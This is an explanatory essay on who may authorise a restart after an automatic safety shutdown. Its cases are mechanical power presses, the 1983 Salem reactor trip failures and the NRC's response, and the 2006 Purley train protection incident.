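# Restarting after an automatic shutdown: who decides, and what must be known first

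## What is the difference between resetting a system and restarting it?

A trip is an automatic protective stop. When a sensor reading crosses a set limit, a control system halts the machine without waiting for human approval. Nuclear reactors, trains, chemical plants and factory presses all have this kind of protection, and stock exchanges halt trading on a similar principle. Somebody then has to find out why the system stopped, decide whether it is fit to run, and start it. That decision usually may not be left to the equipment that stopped the system.

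Resetting a system clears its tripped state so that it will accept a command to start, and restarting it then puts it back to work. Pushing back the lever on a household circuit breaker does both, because it restores the current and any heater or saw left switched on begins to run. Machine designers take care to keep the two steps separate so that a person can look at the machine in between.

### One press, from trip to normal running

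A mechanical power press stamps parts out of sheet metal. A motor keeps a flywheel turning, and a clutch connects the flywheel to a crankshaft, which drives a heavy slide down onto the die where the metal lies. Operators often place each piece by hand, which puts their fingers where the slide comes down. One common safeguard is a light curtain, a row of beams across the front of the press. If a hand breaks a beam while the slide descends, the control system releases the clutch and applies the brake.

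Detection and stopping both belong to the machine, because no person is quick enough. The American rule for these machines, eCFR's *Mechanical power presses* (the eCFR is the federal government's online code of regulations), sets the least distance between the curtain and the die:

Ds = 63 inches per second × Ts

The safety distance (Ds) is the time the press takes to stop (Ts) multiplied by 63 inches (1.6 meters) per second, an assumed speed for a moving hand. A press that stops in 0.20 seconds needs its light curtain more than 12.6 inches from the die. No supervisor could see the hand, judge the danger and press a button in that time.

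The formula also explains a second kind of trip. Suppose the curtain stands 14 inches out, which covers stopping times up to about 0.22 seconds. Brakes wear, and once the press takes 0.23 seconds to stop, a hand could reach the die first. A brake monitor therefore checks every stroke and blocks the next one when the stopping time has outgrown the distance, even if nobody's hand was anywhere near. (The American rule, confusingly, uses "trip" for setting off a stroke.)

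The press must then stay stopped. Its brake engages by itself and needs outside power to release, so it holds the slide if the power is cut. The main switch can be locked only in the Off position. Engineers call this the safe state, meaning that people can leave the halted system without it causing harm.

After the automatic shutdown, people diagnose the cause. An operator who felt a glove catch the beam may know it at once. If the brake monitor blocked the stroke, a mechanic has to examine the brake. In larger installations, the diagnosis is part of a post-trip review, which also covers whether the protective equipment worked.

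Repair is often a different person's job. In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) reserve repairs on equipment that carries a specific risk for people whom the employer has designated and trained for that work. The eCFR rule requires the repair to be finished before the press runs again, with a dated and signed record. On presses where the light curtain starts each stroke, an employer must get approval from a validation organization before making any adjustment to the monitor, including one that would tolerate a slower brake. If the stopping time exceeds the limit, the mechanic must work on the brake or whatever else is slowing the stop. For machines that learn, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, prohibits both the machine and its operator from changing settings or rules where the change could lead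 to a hazard.

Nobody resets the press until this point. Resetting often means pushing a single button, which leaves the press ready but not moving. Allowing it to run requires a judgment, and the power to give that permission is called restart authority. After a trivial stop, the operator may exercise that authority alone, in the same minute as the reset. After tool-setting that has disturbed the guards, British law gives it to someone else. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes an "appointed person", whom the employer names in writing and who must have the training and competence to inspect and test the press before it goes back into use.

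The operator then restarts the press with its ordinary controls. Afterwards, the brake monitor continues to check every stroke, and the appointed person must test each press in use within the first four hours of every working period.

### The machinery rule

An emergency stop is a red button, usually mushroom-shaped, that anyone near a machine can press. It latches, meaning that the stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases the button. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing it "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), has the same rule: "The reset shall not initiate machine start up." While the stop is in force, no start command may take effect on the operations it has halted.

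Manual reset was not always part of the standard. ISO (2006) listed it among the significant changes from the 1996 edition. The 2006 edition also allowed reset only at the place where someone had initiated the stop, according to the catalog summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Resetting there brings a person back to where the trouble was. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, tells users to check why someone pressed the button and confirm that the machine is safe before they release the button. If a person at the button cannot see the whole danger area, Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* suggests additional reset devices, so that someone also has to look from the other side.

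Strictly, this rule covers only stops that a person triggers by pressing a button. Other provisions extend it to trips. The Machinery Regulation requires a voluntary act on a control meant for the purpose to start a machine, or to restart it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". The British regulations likewise require a deliberate action. ISO 13849-1 covers the reset after a safeguard has stopped the machine. According to PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, documentation for an industrial control system, one condition for this reset is that all safety functions and protective equipment must be in working order.

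Some automatic restarts are still allowed. The text on EUR-Lex lets a machine in automatic mode restart after a stoppage without human intervention if this doesn't create a hazardous situation, and the British regulations exempt the normal cycle of an automatic device. Some equipment retries by itself and goes into lockout only if the fault returns. It then stays off until a person intervenes.

The American press rule keeps such an exception narrow. In the mode where the light curtain starts each stroke, the press cycles as soon as the operator's hands have left the beams, with no button to push, and may do so hundreds of times in a shift. But if the operator hits the red stop, someone opens an interlocked guard, or the press stands idle for longer than a timer allows (30 seconds at most), it cannot start this way again until the operator performs a separate reset.

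### Genuine trips, spurious trips and other halts

Diagnosis must establish whether the trip was genuine or spurious. In a genuine trip, the hazard was present and the protection detected it, as when a hand enters the beam. In a spurious trip, the hazard was absent and a faulty sensor, setting or signal stopped the machine, as when grease on a lens blocks the light. The press behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell from the stop alone which kind occurred. After a run of spurious trips, people come to expect that the next one will be spurious too.

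Accepting a familiar explanation without checking it can be fatal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, describes a toxic release at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014. High-pressure alarms sounded in the control room during the night, and staff attributed them to a common, long-standing problem with condensate, mostly water, in the vent pipes. The pressure actually came from liquid methyl mercaptan, and four workers died in the release. The case involved alarms rather than automatic shutdowns, so it bears only on diagnosis, but a restart procedure that allows the same assumption seems to carry a similar risk.

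Perez describes a 2017 case in which investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, which were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Apparently nothing had gone wrong in the chemical process, so the shutdown was spurious by the usual definition. A manager who restarted the plant for that reason would have run it while an attacker controlled its safety equipment. A shutdown should therefore be called spurious only after an investigation has identified what produced the false signal.

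A failure of the trip system is a different problem, because the original hazard may have gone while the protection against the next one is not working. The American rule requires that an internal fault in a light curtain not prevent the normal stop, that it block the next stroke until someone has corrected it, and that the system indicate it. Such a fault interrupts production. The dangerous fault is one that goes undetected, so that the slide keeps moving when a hand passes through the beams. If a colleague then stops the press with the red button, it may look normal afterwards, but it should not run until someone has repaired the curtain.

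The colleague's stop and a regulator's grounding of an aircraft fleet are both ordered stops. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 and issued a directive specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. The Boeing 787, grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents, returned to service once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez divides such cases into detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return, which is close to the sequence on the press. He also notes that neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

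Stops ordered by a person are good evidence about restarts, since the later steps are much the same as after an automatic shutdown. They are of little use in deciding where to set a trip limit, because no instrument reading had crossed one. Unlike with an automatic shutdown, investigators can ask the person who ordered the stop why they did it.

### Why only the stop is automatic

A needless stop usually just wastes time, but a wrong restart can bring the hazard back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop costs $50 in lost output and a crushed hand costs $500,000. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an injury that the stop would prevent is above 1 in 10,000, so a designer can choose a sensitive limit and accept many false stops. Once the press has halted, the same reasoning supports delaying the restart, because another $50 of checking is worthwhile if it lowers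 the chance of injury on restart by more than 1 in 10,000. Injury is also probably more likely than before the trip, since a trip is some evidence that something is wrong, and the next stroke will depend on the same brake, which may have only just caught the slide.

The two decisions also require different information. A trip compares a reading with a limit, but a restart depends on things the sensors may not measure, such as whether the mechanic has finished with the brake or still has an arm behind the guard. People come closer to a machine once it has stopped, to clear a jam or look for the fault. The British regulations therefore require that the operator can make sure from the controls that nobody is in danger. Where that is not reasonably practicable, they require a safe system of work, or, if neither is reasonably practicable, a warning before the start. For autonomous mobile machinery,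 the Machinery Regulation lets a remote supervisor start the machine only if they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

ISO asks designers to arrange emergency stops so that nobody has to consider the effects before pressing the button. With a start button, the operator should consider the effects first. But requiring a human decision helps only to the extent that the person has information the machine lacks. An operator who clears every trip without thinking delays the restart without adding any information.

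### When stopping does harm

Halting a machine does not always make it safe, although all of the above assumes that it does. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw its riders, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. Cutting all power to a machine tool can release a workpiece held by a magnetic chuck, and according to the emergency-stop standard, such auxiliary equipment may have to keep running. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in a set order.

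A system can stop successfully and fail to stay stopped much later. On the evening of July 5, 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The train was held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. Air leaked from the brakes, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, although nobody had restarted anything. It derailed in the center of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that the regulators' response concerned how crews must secure a stopped train.

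When the halted state is itself dangerous, delay adds risk as well as reducing output, so there may be both a safety and a commercial argument for restarting quickly. A nuclear reactor has a version of this problem because its fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction has ended. Operators must therefore keep a tripped reactor cooled while they wait for permission to restart it.

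## Who may restart a reactor that has shut itself down?

After an ordinary reactor trip in the United States, the power station's managers usually decide when to restart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, expects them to investigate first, and gets directly involved when something more serious has gone wrong. Much of what it expects goes back to February 1983, when the automatic trip failed on a reactor at the Salem station in New Jersey. Staff restarted the reactor without noticing the failure, and the automatic trip failed again three days after the first failure.

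### How a trip worked at Salem

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Salem, electric power held the rods out of the core and reached them through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods lost power and dropped into the core, so one breaker could stick closed without preventing a shutdown.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the failures, explains that each breaker had two devices that could open it. When the protection system cut the voltage to the undervoltage attachment, a latch released and a lever lifted the breaker's trip bar. The shunt trip instead needed a current to open the breaker. An automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments, while the operators' manual trip switch worked both devices. A reactor trip is also called a "scram", and engineers call a failure to trip on demand an "anticipated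 transient without scram", or ATWS.

### Two failures in three days

On February 22, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when part of the plant lost electricity during a change of supply. Many alarms sounded, some equipment and instruments stopped working, and the water level fell quickly in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the J-shaped handle off the switch and had to put it back. At almost the same moment, the water level reached the limit for an automatic trip and the protection system sent the signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip succeeded about three seconds after the signal.

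The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* describes how workers restarted a reactor after investigators missed a breaker failure. The crew thought they had shut the reactor down themselves, and the investigators focused on why they had tripped it by hand.

According to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, low water in a steam generator set off another trip signal at 12:21 a.m. on February 25, with the reactor at 12 percent power. Again, neither breaker opened. This time, the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand because they checked the state of the plant before acting on the alarm. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, records that the operators took about half an hour to recognize that the protection system had failed. The owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, reread the computer printout from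 February 22 and found the earlier failure only after an NRC team arrived the next day and began asking questions.

The NRC later estimated the probability that each event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. Its model took the failure of both breakers as given and assumed a 10 percent chance that the operators would also fail to trip the reactor by hand. After that, any of three further failures would lead to core damage:

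P = 0.1 × (0.0088 + 0.0043 + 0.0099) = 0.0023

The figures in brackets are the chances of failing to limit pressure in the reactor's cooling system, of losing the backup water supply to the steam generators, and of failing to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. The result is about 1 in 430 for each event, or 0.0046 for the two together. The estimate may be too high because the analysts did not adjust the model for low power, when the reactor may have needed less backup water and fewer relief valves. Still, half of the total comes from the February 25 event, which a better review of the February 22 shutdown would probably have prevented.

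The breakers had also given earlier warnings:

| Date | Unit | What happened | Breakers that failed to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1982 | 2 | Routine test | One |
| January 6, 1983 | 2 | Automatic trip on low water level | One |
| February 20, 1983 | 1 | Reactor trips | None |
| February 22, 1983 | 1 | Trip signal at 20 percent power | Both |
| February 25, 1983 | 1 | Trip signal at 12 percent power | Both |

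In January, one breaker stuck, but the other opened and the reactor still tripped. Staff blamed dirt and corrosion, then cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage attachments on all the Unit 1 breakers, including the one that had stuck. They treated the equipment as unimportant to safety, so no quality inspector reviewed the work. On February 20, both breakers opened properly, which would have made the repair look successful.

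Routine testing also had a gap. Staff exercised the breakers every week using the shunt trip, which an automatic signal did not use. They tested the undervoltage attachment on each main breaker only once every two months.

### The records from February 22

The most useful record was the sequence-of-events printout, a computer's list of signals and equipment actions in the order they occurred. A careful reading showed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, which came before the manual trip. But the reader had to know that a working breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so a three-second delay meant a failure. According to Dircks, the operations staff were not familiar enough with the printout to interpret the timing of its entries, and may not have known in detail how quickly the equipment should respond.

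The control room also had a panel showing which alarm had come first and another showing the state of the protection system. Both gave evidence of the failure on February 25, but the operators neither understood nor trusted them. The operators the NRC interviewed could not say whether one red light meant that the system had sent a trip signal or that a breaker had opened.

Their distrust was partly justified. In tests after the failures, the company found that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set off the trip alarm and appear on the printout without fully activating the protection system. A trip entry on the printout therefore did not prove that the breakers should have opened, and a reviewer needed to compare it with the other records.

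Salem's staff had reviewed each trip without a formal procedure. Nobody was required to ask whether the automatic system would have stopped the reactor if the operators had done nothing.

### What the NRC wanted before Salem restarted

The managers could no longer decide on their own to restart the reactors. NRC chairman Palladino (1983) told New Jersey's governor that the company had committed to keep Unit 1 shut down until the NRC was sure that the repairs would make it safe. The same condition applied to Unit 2, which was already shut down for refueling.

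The cause was hard to find, partly because staff had disturbed the evidence. Shortly after the February 25 failure, they lubricated all but one of the failed undervoltage attachments, and nobody could make those fail again. The remaining one was later damaged and was unavailable for inspection. Westinghouse, which supplied the breakers, examined an attachment and blamed maintenance. It could not rule out excessive friction, because the lubrication and handling would have hidden it. The NRC's consultants agreed that poor maintenance had contributed, but they also found latch surfaces the manufacturer had left rough. Westinghouse had begun smoothing these surfaces by hand in 1973, after making Salem's original parts.

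*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reported that by April 11 the NRC's staff had concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. They judged the cause "sufficiently identified for restart", which is a weaker claim than that it was fully explained. They relied as much on new parts and tests as on the diagnosis. The company fitted new undervoltage attachments, each already tripped 25 times at Westinghouse, and tested them ten more times on the breakers. It then timed the breakers' response to a signal from the protection system.

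The staff's reports also describe a dispute over what counted as passing. An earlier version of the company's test program allowed an attachment to fail if it then completed a longer series of trips. The NRC's consultants called this wholly inappropriate because even one failure put the mechanism in doubt, and the NRC agreed. Staff also had to measure the force needed to lift each breaker's trip bar. Westinghouse rejected new breakers that needed more than 31 ounces, and the consultants had found one on Unit 1 that needed 38. The company later reported that all four Unit 1 breakers met the limit.

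The company also trained 56 licensed staff in the revised emergency procedure, in sessions of about three hours. NRC reviewers sampled five of the written tests and found that only one trainee had correctly listed the seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand. Another trainee scored 93 percent on one test and 73 percent on a second, and passed because the company averaged the scores. The NRC asked that, before restart, each trainee practice in the control room until they got it right.

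The NRC was willing to allow a restart before anyone knew how long the new parts would last, but it required more frequent tests in the meantime. Within six months of startup, the company had to work out how many operations a breaker could safely perform and how often to replace it. It also planned to run a breaker through up to 2,000 trips on a test bench, and expected to finish by October.

### Generic Letter 83-28

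Other plants could have the same weakness. Salem's failures resembled problems that the NRC had reported to plant owners in bulletins in 1977 and 1979 and a circular in 1981, according to *Issue 75*, the NRC's later account of the follow-up. After Salem, other types of breaker also had problems at two more plants, McGuire and San Onofre, according to an NRC record.

On July 8, 1983, the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually known as Generic Letter 83-28, to every company that operated a reactor, held a construction permit or had applied for an operating license. These companies were to have a post-trip review program that ensured the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". At Salem, staff had a plausible explanation for the February 22 shutdown but had not checked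 the equipment's response.

The letter also covered maintenance, testing and the records that a review would need. The NRC wanted plants with breakers like Salem's to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that the signal would work both trip devices, as the manual switch already did.

An enclosure listed what an owner's description of its review program should include: the criteria for an acceptable restart, the people responsible, their training, the sources of information, and a method for comparing what happened with what should have happened. The description should also cover events that need an independent assessment. For example, if staff cannot positively identify the cause, a competent group should be consulted before anyone authorizes a restart. Owners also needed guidelines for preserving physical evidence. At Salem, staff had partly destroyed such evidence with lubricant.

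The cover letter calls for full understanding, but the enclosure allows a restart when nobody has found the cause. In practice, the NRC asked for an investigation and a second opinion, and left the final judgment to the plant.

The letter also had limited legal force. The NRC sent it under a regulation that let it demand information, so owners had to reply under oath within 120 days, describing how far they complied and what improvements they planned. Owners could decline an item if they gave a safety reason, and could support their case by comparing costs and benefits. They had to address post-trip review, but the letter did not set a uniform rule on when a reactor could restart.

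### A post-trip review in practice

Salem's own procedure, AD-16, shows what such a program looks like. Two people carry out the review, the senior shift supervisor and another shift supervisor who has qualified as a shift technical advisor. Both hold senior operator licenses. They record:

- the condition of the reactor before the event, who was on duty and what work was under way
- any important equipment that was out of service
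- whether the trip was automatic or manual
- the sequence-of-events printout, other alarm printouts and the control room's recorder charts
- alarms that were unusual for the event, and expected alarms that did not sound
- repairs needed before startup

The list includes expected alarms that did not sound, because a silent instrument may be faulty. The reviewers also question the people involved, write an account of the event and attach the records to a form.

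Who may authorize a restart then depends on the outcome. If the cause is clear and all equipment worked as designed, the operations manager may authorize it. If the cause is unclear or there is any doubt about the equipment, staff must investigate further and take their findings to the Station Operations Review Committee, the plant's safety committee. The general manager may authorize the restart after receiving the committee's recommendations and determining that the reactor can restart safely.

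NRC staff asked why the general manager did not make every restart decision, since he was responsible for the whole plant. The company replied that he or his assistant would always hear about a trip and could overrule the operations manager. A deputy with the same qualifications could authorize a restart when the operations manager was away. The NRC accepted this arrangement. It keeps routine decisions with people who know the plant's daily condition, but relies on them to recognize when an event is not routine.

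Reviewers following AD-16 might still have missed the February 22 failure. They would have known why the crew tripped the reactor, and they would have seen the rods drop. If they had misread the printout, they could have classified the event as clearly understood, and the operations manager could have approved the restart without the committee. The committee eventually reviews every trip, but it may review a routine one after the reactor is running again.

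The NRC judged that training operators on the February printouts would not ensure that they could interpret others. The company therefore agreed that a supervisor of instruments and controls, who understood the printouts and the normal response times, would personally read each printout before restart. This seems the most likely of the changes to the review to have caught the original failure.

Public Service Company of Colorado divided the work differently at Fort St. Vrain, a reactor unlike the water-cooled ones at most American plants. The company's procedure, SMAP-7, required the shift supervisor to inform the more senior station manager if a trip fell into a class called Condition III, or if staff could not agree on its class (Public Service Company of Colorado, 1986).

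Before deciding on a restart, the station manager considered whether staff had found and corrected the cause of the shutdown, whether the important equipment had worked, and whether the plant had responded as expected. Some repairs and tests could wait until plant conditions allowed them. If staff had not positively identified the cause, he had to decide whether they had adequately analyzed it and the surrounding circumstances, so he could apparently approve a restart without knowing why the reactor had shut down.

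### A petition for an eight-hour limit

John F. Doherty petitioned the NRC in November 1985 to limit this discretion. His proposed rule, PRM-50-40, would have required a plant that could not determine the cause of a trip within eight hours to put the reactor into cold shutdown while it studied the event further. In cold shutdown, a water-cooled reactor's coolant is below its boiling point, so the plant is further from ready to run than it is right after a trip.

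Doherty took the idea from an NRC task force's report on Salem. The report described a company that already had such a policy and praised it as an example of the questioning attitude the NRC wanted from plant owners. Doherty wrote that Salem had instead allowed senior managers to authorize a restart when nobody could identify the cause.

His best argument is that an unexplained fault may still be present when the reactor returns to power. The people who decide whether to accept that risk also have a duty to produce electricity. A fixed rule would take the decision away from them before they could persuade themselves that the trip was unimportant. The existing company policy also suggested that an owner could operate under such a limit.

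Public Service Company of Colorado opposed the petition in May 1986. It argued that the NRC and plant owners had already dealt with the problem through Generic Letter 83-28, that plants did not all use the term "cold shutdown", and that existing procedures recognized the differences between reactors. The point about differences has some merit, because a rule written for one design could fit another badly. In an internal memo, Fort St. Vrain's station manager noted that cold shutdown raised different considerations there than at a water-cooled reactor.

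The claim that the problem was already solved is weaker. The company wrote to the NRC that the station manager's decision would include determining that the cause was "known and corrected". But the page of SMAP-7 enclosed with the letter also contained the exception for an unidentified cause. Doherty was asking the NRC to remove this exception, and the letter did not discuss it.

Doherty's rule would probably not have prevented the second Salem failure. After the February 22 shutdown, staff believed they knew its cause, so the eight-hour limit would not have applied. Their explanation was correct but incomplete, because they had overlooked the failed breakers. A time limit might encourage staff to settle for the first plausible explanation, especially when an outage is expensive and xenon, a fission by-product that builds up after a shutdown, can delay a restart.

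A better rule for the Salem case would require evidence that the protective equipment had worked, whether or not staff thought they knew the cause. Generic Letter 83-28 calls for this evidence, and AD-16 provides a way to obtain it. Doherty's proposal addresses a different case, in which staff admit they have no explanation. A plant could adopt both requirements.

### When the regulator takes part

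Salem had three levels of authority for restarting a reactor. The operations manager could approve a restart after a trip that staff clearly understood, and the general manager decided harder cases with advice from the safety committee. After the protection system had failed, the reactor stayed shut down until the NRC was satisfied. Chairman Palladino described this wait for the NRC as a commitment by the company.

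The NRC then looked at its own part in such decisions. After Salem, it set its staff twelve tasks. One was to improve how they judged the safety significance of an event and its effect on continued operation or restart. Another was to consider general operating criteria, which would have put good operating practice into regulations, just as existing criteria governed design. A task force surveyed existing rules, and after reviewing its work the staff recommended against new criteria, preferring to correct any gaps within the existing regulations.

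That approach lets the regulator adapt its demands to each plant, but owners and the public have less idea in advance of what a restart will require. *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined this problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It found that the NRC had approved a plan of corrections, carried out several inspections, held public meetings and approved the restart without criteria for what the NRC or the owner should do after a shutdown. The title suggests that the GAO was more concerned about the missing criteria than about the steps the NRC took.

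A similar question arose over reactors that stay shut for a long time. In 2016, David Lochbaum filed a petition asking the NRC to define an "extended shutdown" and set requirements for restarting from one. According to the NRC's summary, the petitioners argued that the existing rules did not manage the risk of a plant that its owner might someday want to run again. The NRC denied the petition in *Power Reactors in Extended Shutdowns* (2020).

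## Who may let a train move again after its protection system has stopped it?

On Britain's main railway, a driver can release the brakes about a minute after the protection system has stopped the train, but may not drive on until the signaller agrees. The signaller works in a control center, often out of sight of the train, and sets the signals and the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another). The signaller has information that the driver cannot get from the cab, whereas the people who approve a reactor restart mostly study the same records as the people who ask for it.

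### How the system stops a train

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal without authority or approaches one too fast. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by an industry working group, describes two pairs of radio transmitters between the rails. The pair at the signal is live while the signal is red and triggers the brakes of any train that passes over it, whatever the train's speed.

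The other pair lies on the approach, usually 15 to 450 meters before the signal. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on:

Set speed = distance between the two transmitters ÷ timer setting

For example, if the timer were set to one second, transmitters 20 meters apart would stop any train traveling faster than 20 meters per second (about 45 mph).

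TPWS may stop a train only after it has passed the signal. Its designers assumed braking at 12 percent of gravity, or about 1.18 meters per second squared. A train that passes the signal at 40 mph (17.9 meters per second) then needs 17.9² ÷ (2 × 1.18), or about 136 meters, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. The design allows for 180 meters of clear track beyond the signal. A train that trips the system at a red signal therefore often stops beyond it, possibly close to a junction that another train is about to cross.

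### What the driver may do alone

In Britain, the signaller has the authority to let a train move again after the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) has stopped it, and the railway's Rule Book requires the driver to contact the signaller immediately. When TPWS stops the train, a red light flashes in the cab. The driver presses a button to acknowledge it, and the brakes release 60 seconds after they came on. The driver can then apply power without calling anyone, according to *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. The industry term for resetting TPWS and driving on without contacting the signaller is "reset and continue".

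A driver can see the track and signals ahead, but a green signal may be meant for another train. The signaller's panel shows which stretches of track have trains on them and which routes the signaller has set.

A signaller sometimes lets a train pass a red signal, for instance because the signal has failed. The driver then presses an override button, which suppresses the automatic stop for 20 seconds on a passenger train or 60 seconds on a freight train. *Train Protection Systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says that when a train runs with reduced protection, the signaller's permission should "expressly limit the extent and duration".

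The Rule Book limits distance in a similar way. *GERT8000-S5 Iss 9*, an older issue of the relevant module from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, limits permission to pass a red main signal to the stretch before the next main signal, unless the signaller specifically instructs otherwise. It also withdrew an exception that had let drivers pass one type of red signal without asking.

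After a train has passed a red signal without authority, the signaller and driver complete a form together. Issue 9 brought back an instruction to move the train forward before they complete the form, if necessary, to clear a junction or level crossing or to reach a station.

### Purley, August 2006

On August 18, 2006, a freight locomotive pushed 18 empty wagons out of a yard and into platform 4 at Purley station, south of London. The train was to leave in the opposite direction, for Acton. The driver stopped 12.9 meters short of his signal, which stood on a gantry 5 meters above the rail. He could not see it from his seat, and would have had to stop about 25 meters back to do so. The signal for platform 5 was at his eye level, and when it turned green for a passenger train, he thought it was his.

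He passed his own signal at red at 11:03:09, and TPWS stopped the train 35 meters beyond it. At 11:04:01 he drove off again.

The driver knew that TPWS had applied the brakes, but RAIB considered it likely that he thought it had done so by mistake. RAIB could not be certain because he could not say afterward why he had driven on. He had experienced two false trips at Purley before, which RAIB could not explain. While leaving the yard that morning, he had pressed the override button to prevent another. The override expired about a minute before he passed the red signal. If it had still been active, TPWS would not have stopped him.

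The driver pulled out the key that activates the locomotive's controls and put it back in, instead of waiting for the brakes to release. This shut down the cab and cleared the trip. The method took about 30 seconds and was not the approved one, but other freight drivers used it too. He did not call the signaller. He could see two more green signals ahead, which seemed to confirm that he could proceed, but the signaller had cleared them for the passenger train.

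The passenger train had started to leave platform 5 at the same moment as the freight train. Its driver saw the danger and braked from about 12 mph, stopping 54.5 meters before his signal. The freight train then ran through and damaged points that the signaller had set for the passenger train.

The signaller noticed on his panel that a freight train had passed a red signal, and he sent emergency stop messages to two passenger trains. He had no direct radio link to the freight locomotive, and relaying a message through the national control office would have taken too long, so he turned the next available signal red. The freight driver stopped there, 1,650 yards (1,509 meters) past the first signal, and nobody was hurt. He learned that he had passed a red signal only when he telephoned.

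Two other drivers had already made the same mistake at Purley:

| Date | TPWS at the signal | What happened after the driver passed it | Distance past the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | No | No automatic stop | 1,650 yards |
| November 2002 | Yes | TPWS stopped the train and the driver stayed put | 20 yards |
| August 2006 | Yes | TPWS stopped the train and the driver drove on | 1,650 yards |

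TPWS worked in 2006, but the train went as far past the signal as it had when there was no TPWS. The stop may still have helped, because the passenger train was standing still by the time the freight train moved again.

The driver had 36 years' experience and had never passed a red signal before, but he had slept badly. His employer, the freight company EWS, had not prepared him well. Its 1999 training video on TPWS did not mention calling the signaller, and the manager responsible for assessing him had never been trained in the system. EWS had once told drivers to stop a full locomotive's length before the signals at platforms 4 and 5, but dropped the instruction in 2005 for reasons RAIB could not establish.

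RAIB recommended that EWS put up a marker showing freight drivers where to stop, or keep freight trains from the yard out of platform 4. It also asked the company to train all drivers and assessors in TPWS, including what to do after a trip, and to control how it issued local instructions. It asked RSSB to propose two changes to industry standards. One was to make the cab equipment show clearly when a train had tripped by passing a red signal, if this was reasonably practicable. The other was to stop drivers from using the key to clear a trip.

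Neither change would have created a lockout that only the signaller could release. Such a lockout would have stopped the Purley driver from moving, but it could also trap a train on a junction if the radio failed.

### How often drivers reset and continued

In its 2007 report, RAIB counted 22 cases since July 2001 of drivers continuing without permission after TPWS had stopped their trains. Eighteen involved passenger trains. Of the last 50 trains that TPWS had stopped at signals, four had continued without permission. RAIB also cited an RSSB estimate that the practice was losing safety benefits equal to 13 percent of the remaining risk from trains passing red signals. That risk had fallen by 92 percent in six years, mostly because of TPWS.

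By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed red signals. In 41 of those cases, or about 1 in 23, the driver reset the system and continued without permission. Thirty of the 41 had happened by the end of 2008. The Train Protection Strategy Group gives an average of 0.2 of these TPWS stops a day for the decade to 2014, which implies about 440 stops in the last six years. Drivers continued without permission after 11 of them, or 2.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the earlier years. These estimates are rough and based on few cases, but they suggest that the problem became less common.

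### A light that could mean three things

On the original cab panel, the same red light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, approached something too fast, or braked because the driver had been slow to acknowledge a warning, so drivers could not tell from the light why the train had braked. The warnings come from the older Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn before a signal at caution or danger and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond within two or three seconds. On older trains, the panel was often outside the driver's normal line of sight. At Newport in May 2006, another EWS driver passed a red signal, failed to see the flashing light, and drove on without considering that TPWS had stopped him.

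Between 2007 and 2009, RSSB's research project *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)* developed panels to help drivers work out which system had braked the train. The researchers preferred a version with three indicator lights and a spoken warning when the train passes a red signal or goes too fast. The new designs also prevent drivers from releasing the brakes by shutting down the cab and restarting it, as the driver at Purley had done.

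The industry made the three-light panel compulsory on new trains. For existing trains, an industry working group concluded that the benefit did not justify the cost, and each company decided for itself whether to fit the panel. The new panels alone therefore can't explain the fall in cases by 2014. Operators had also changed their training, and the industry had changed the reporting rules.

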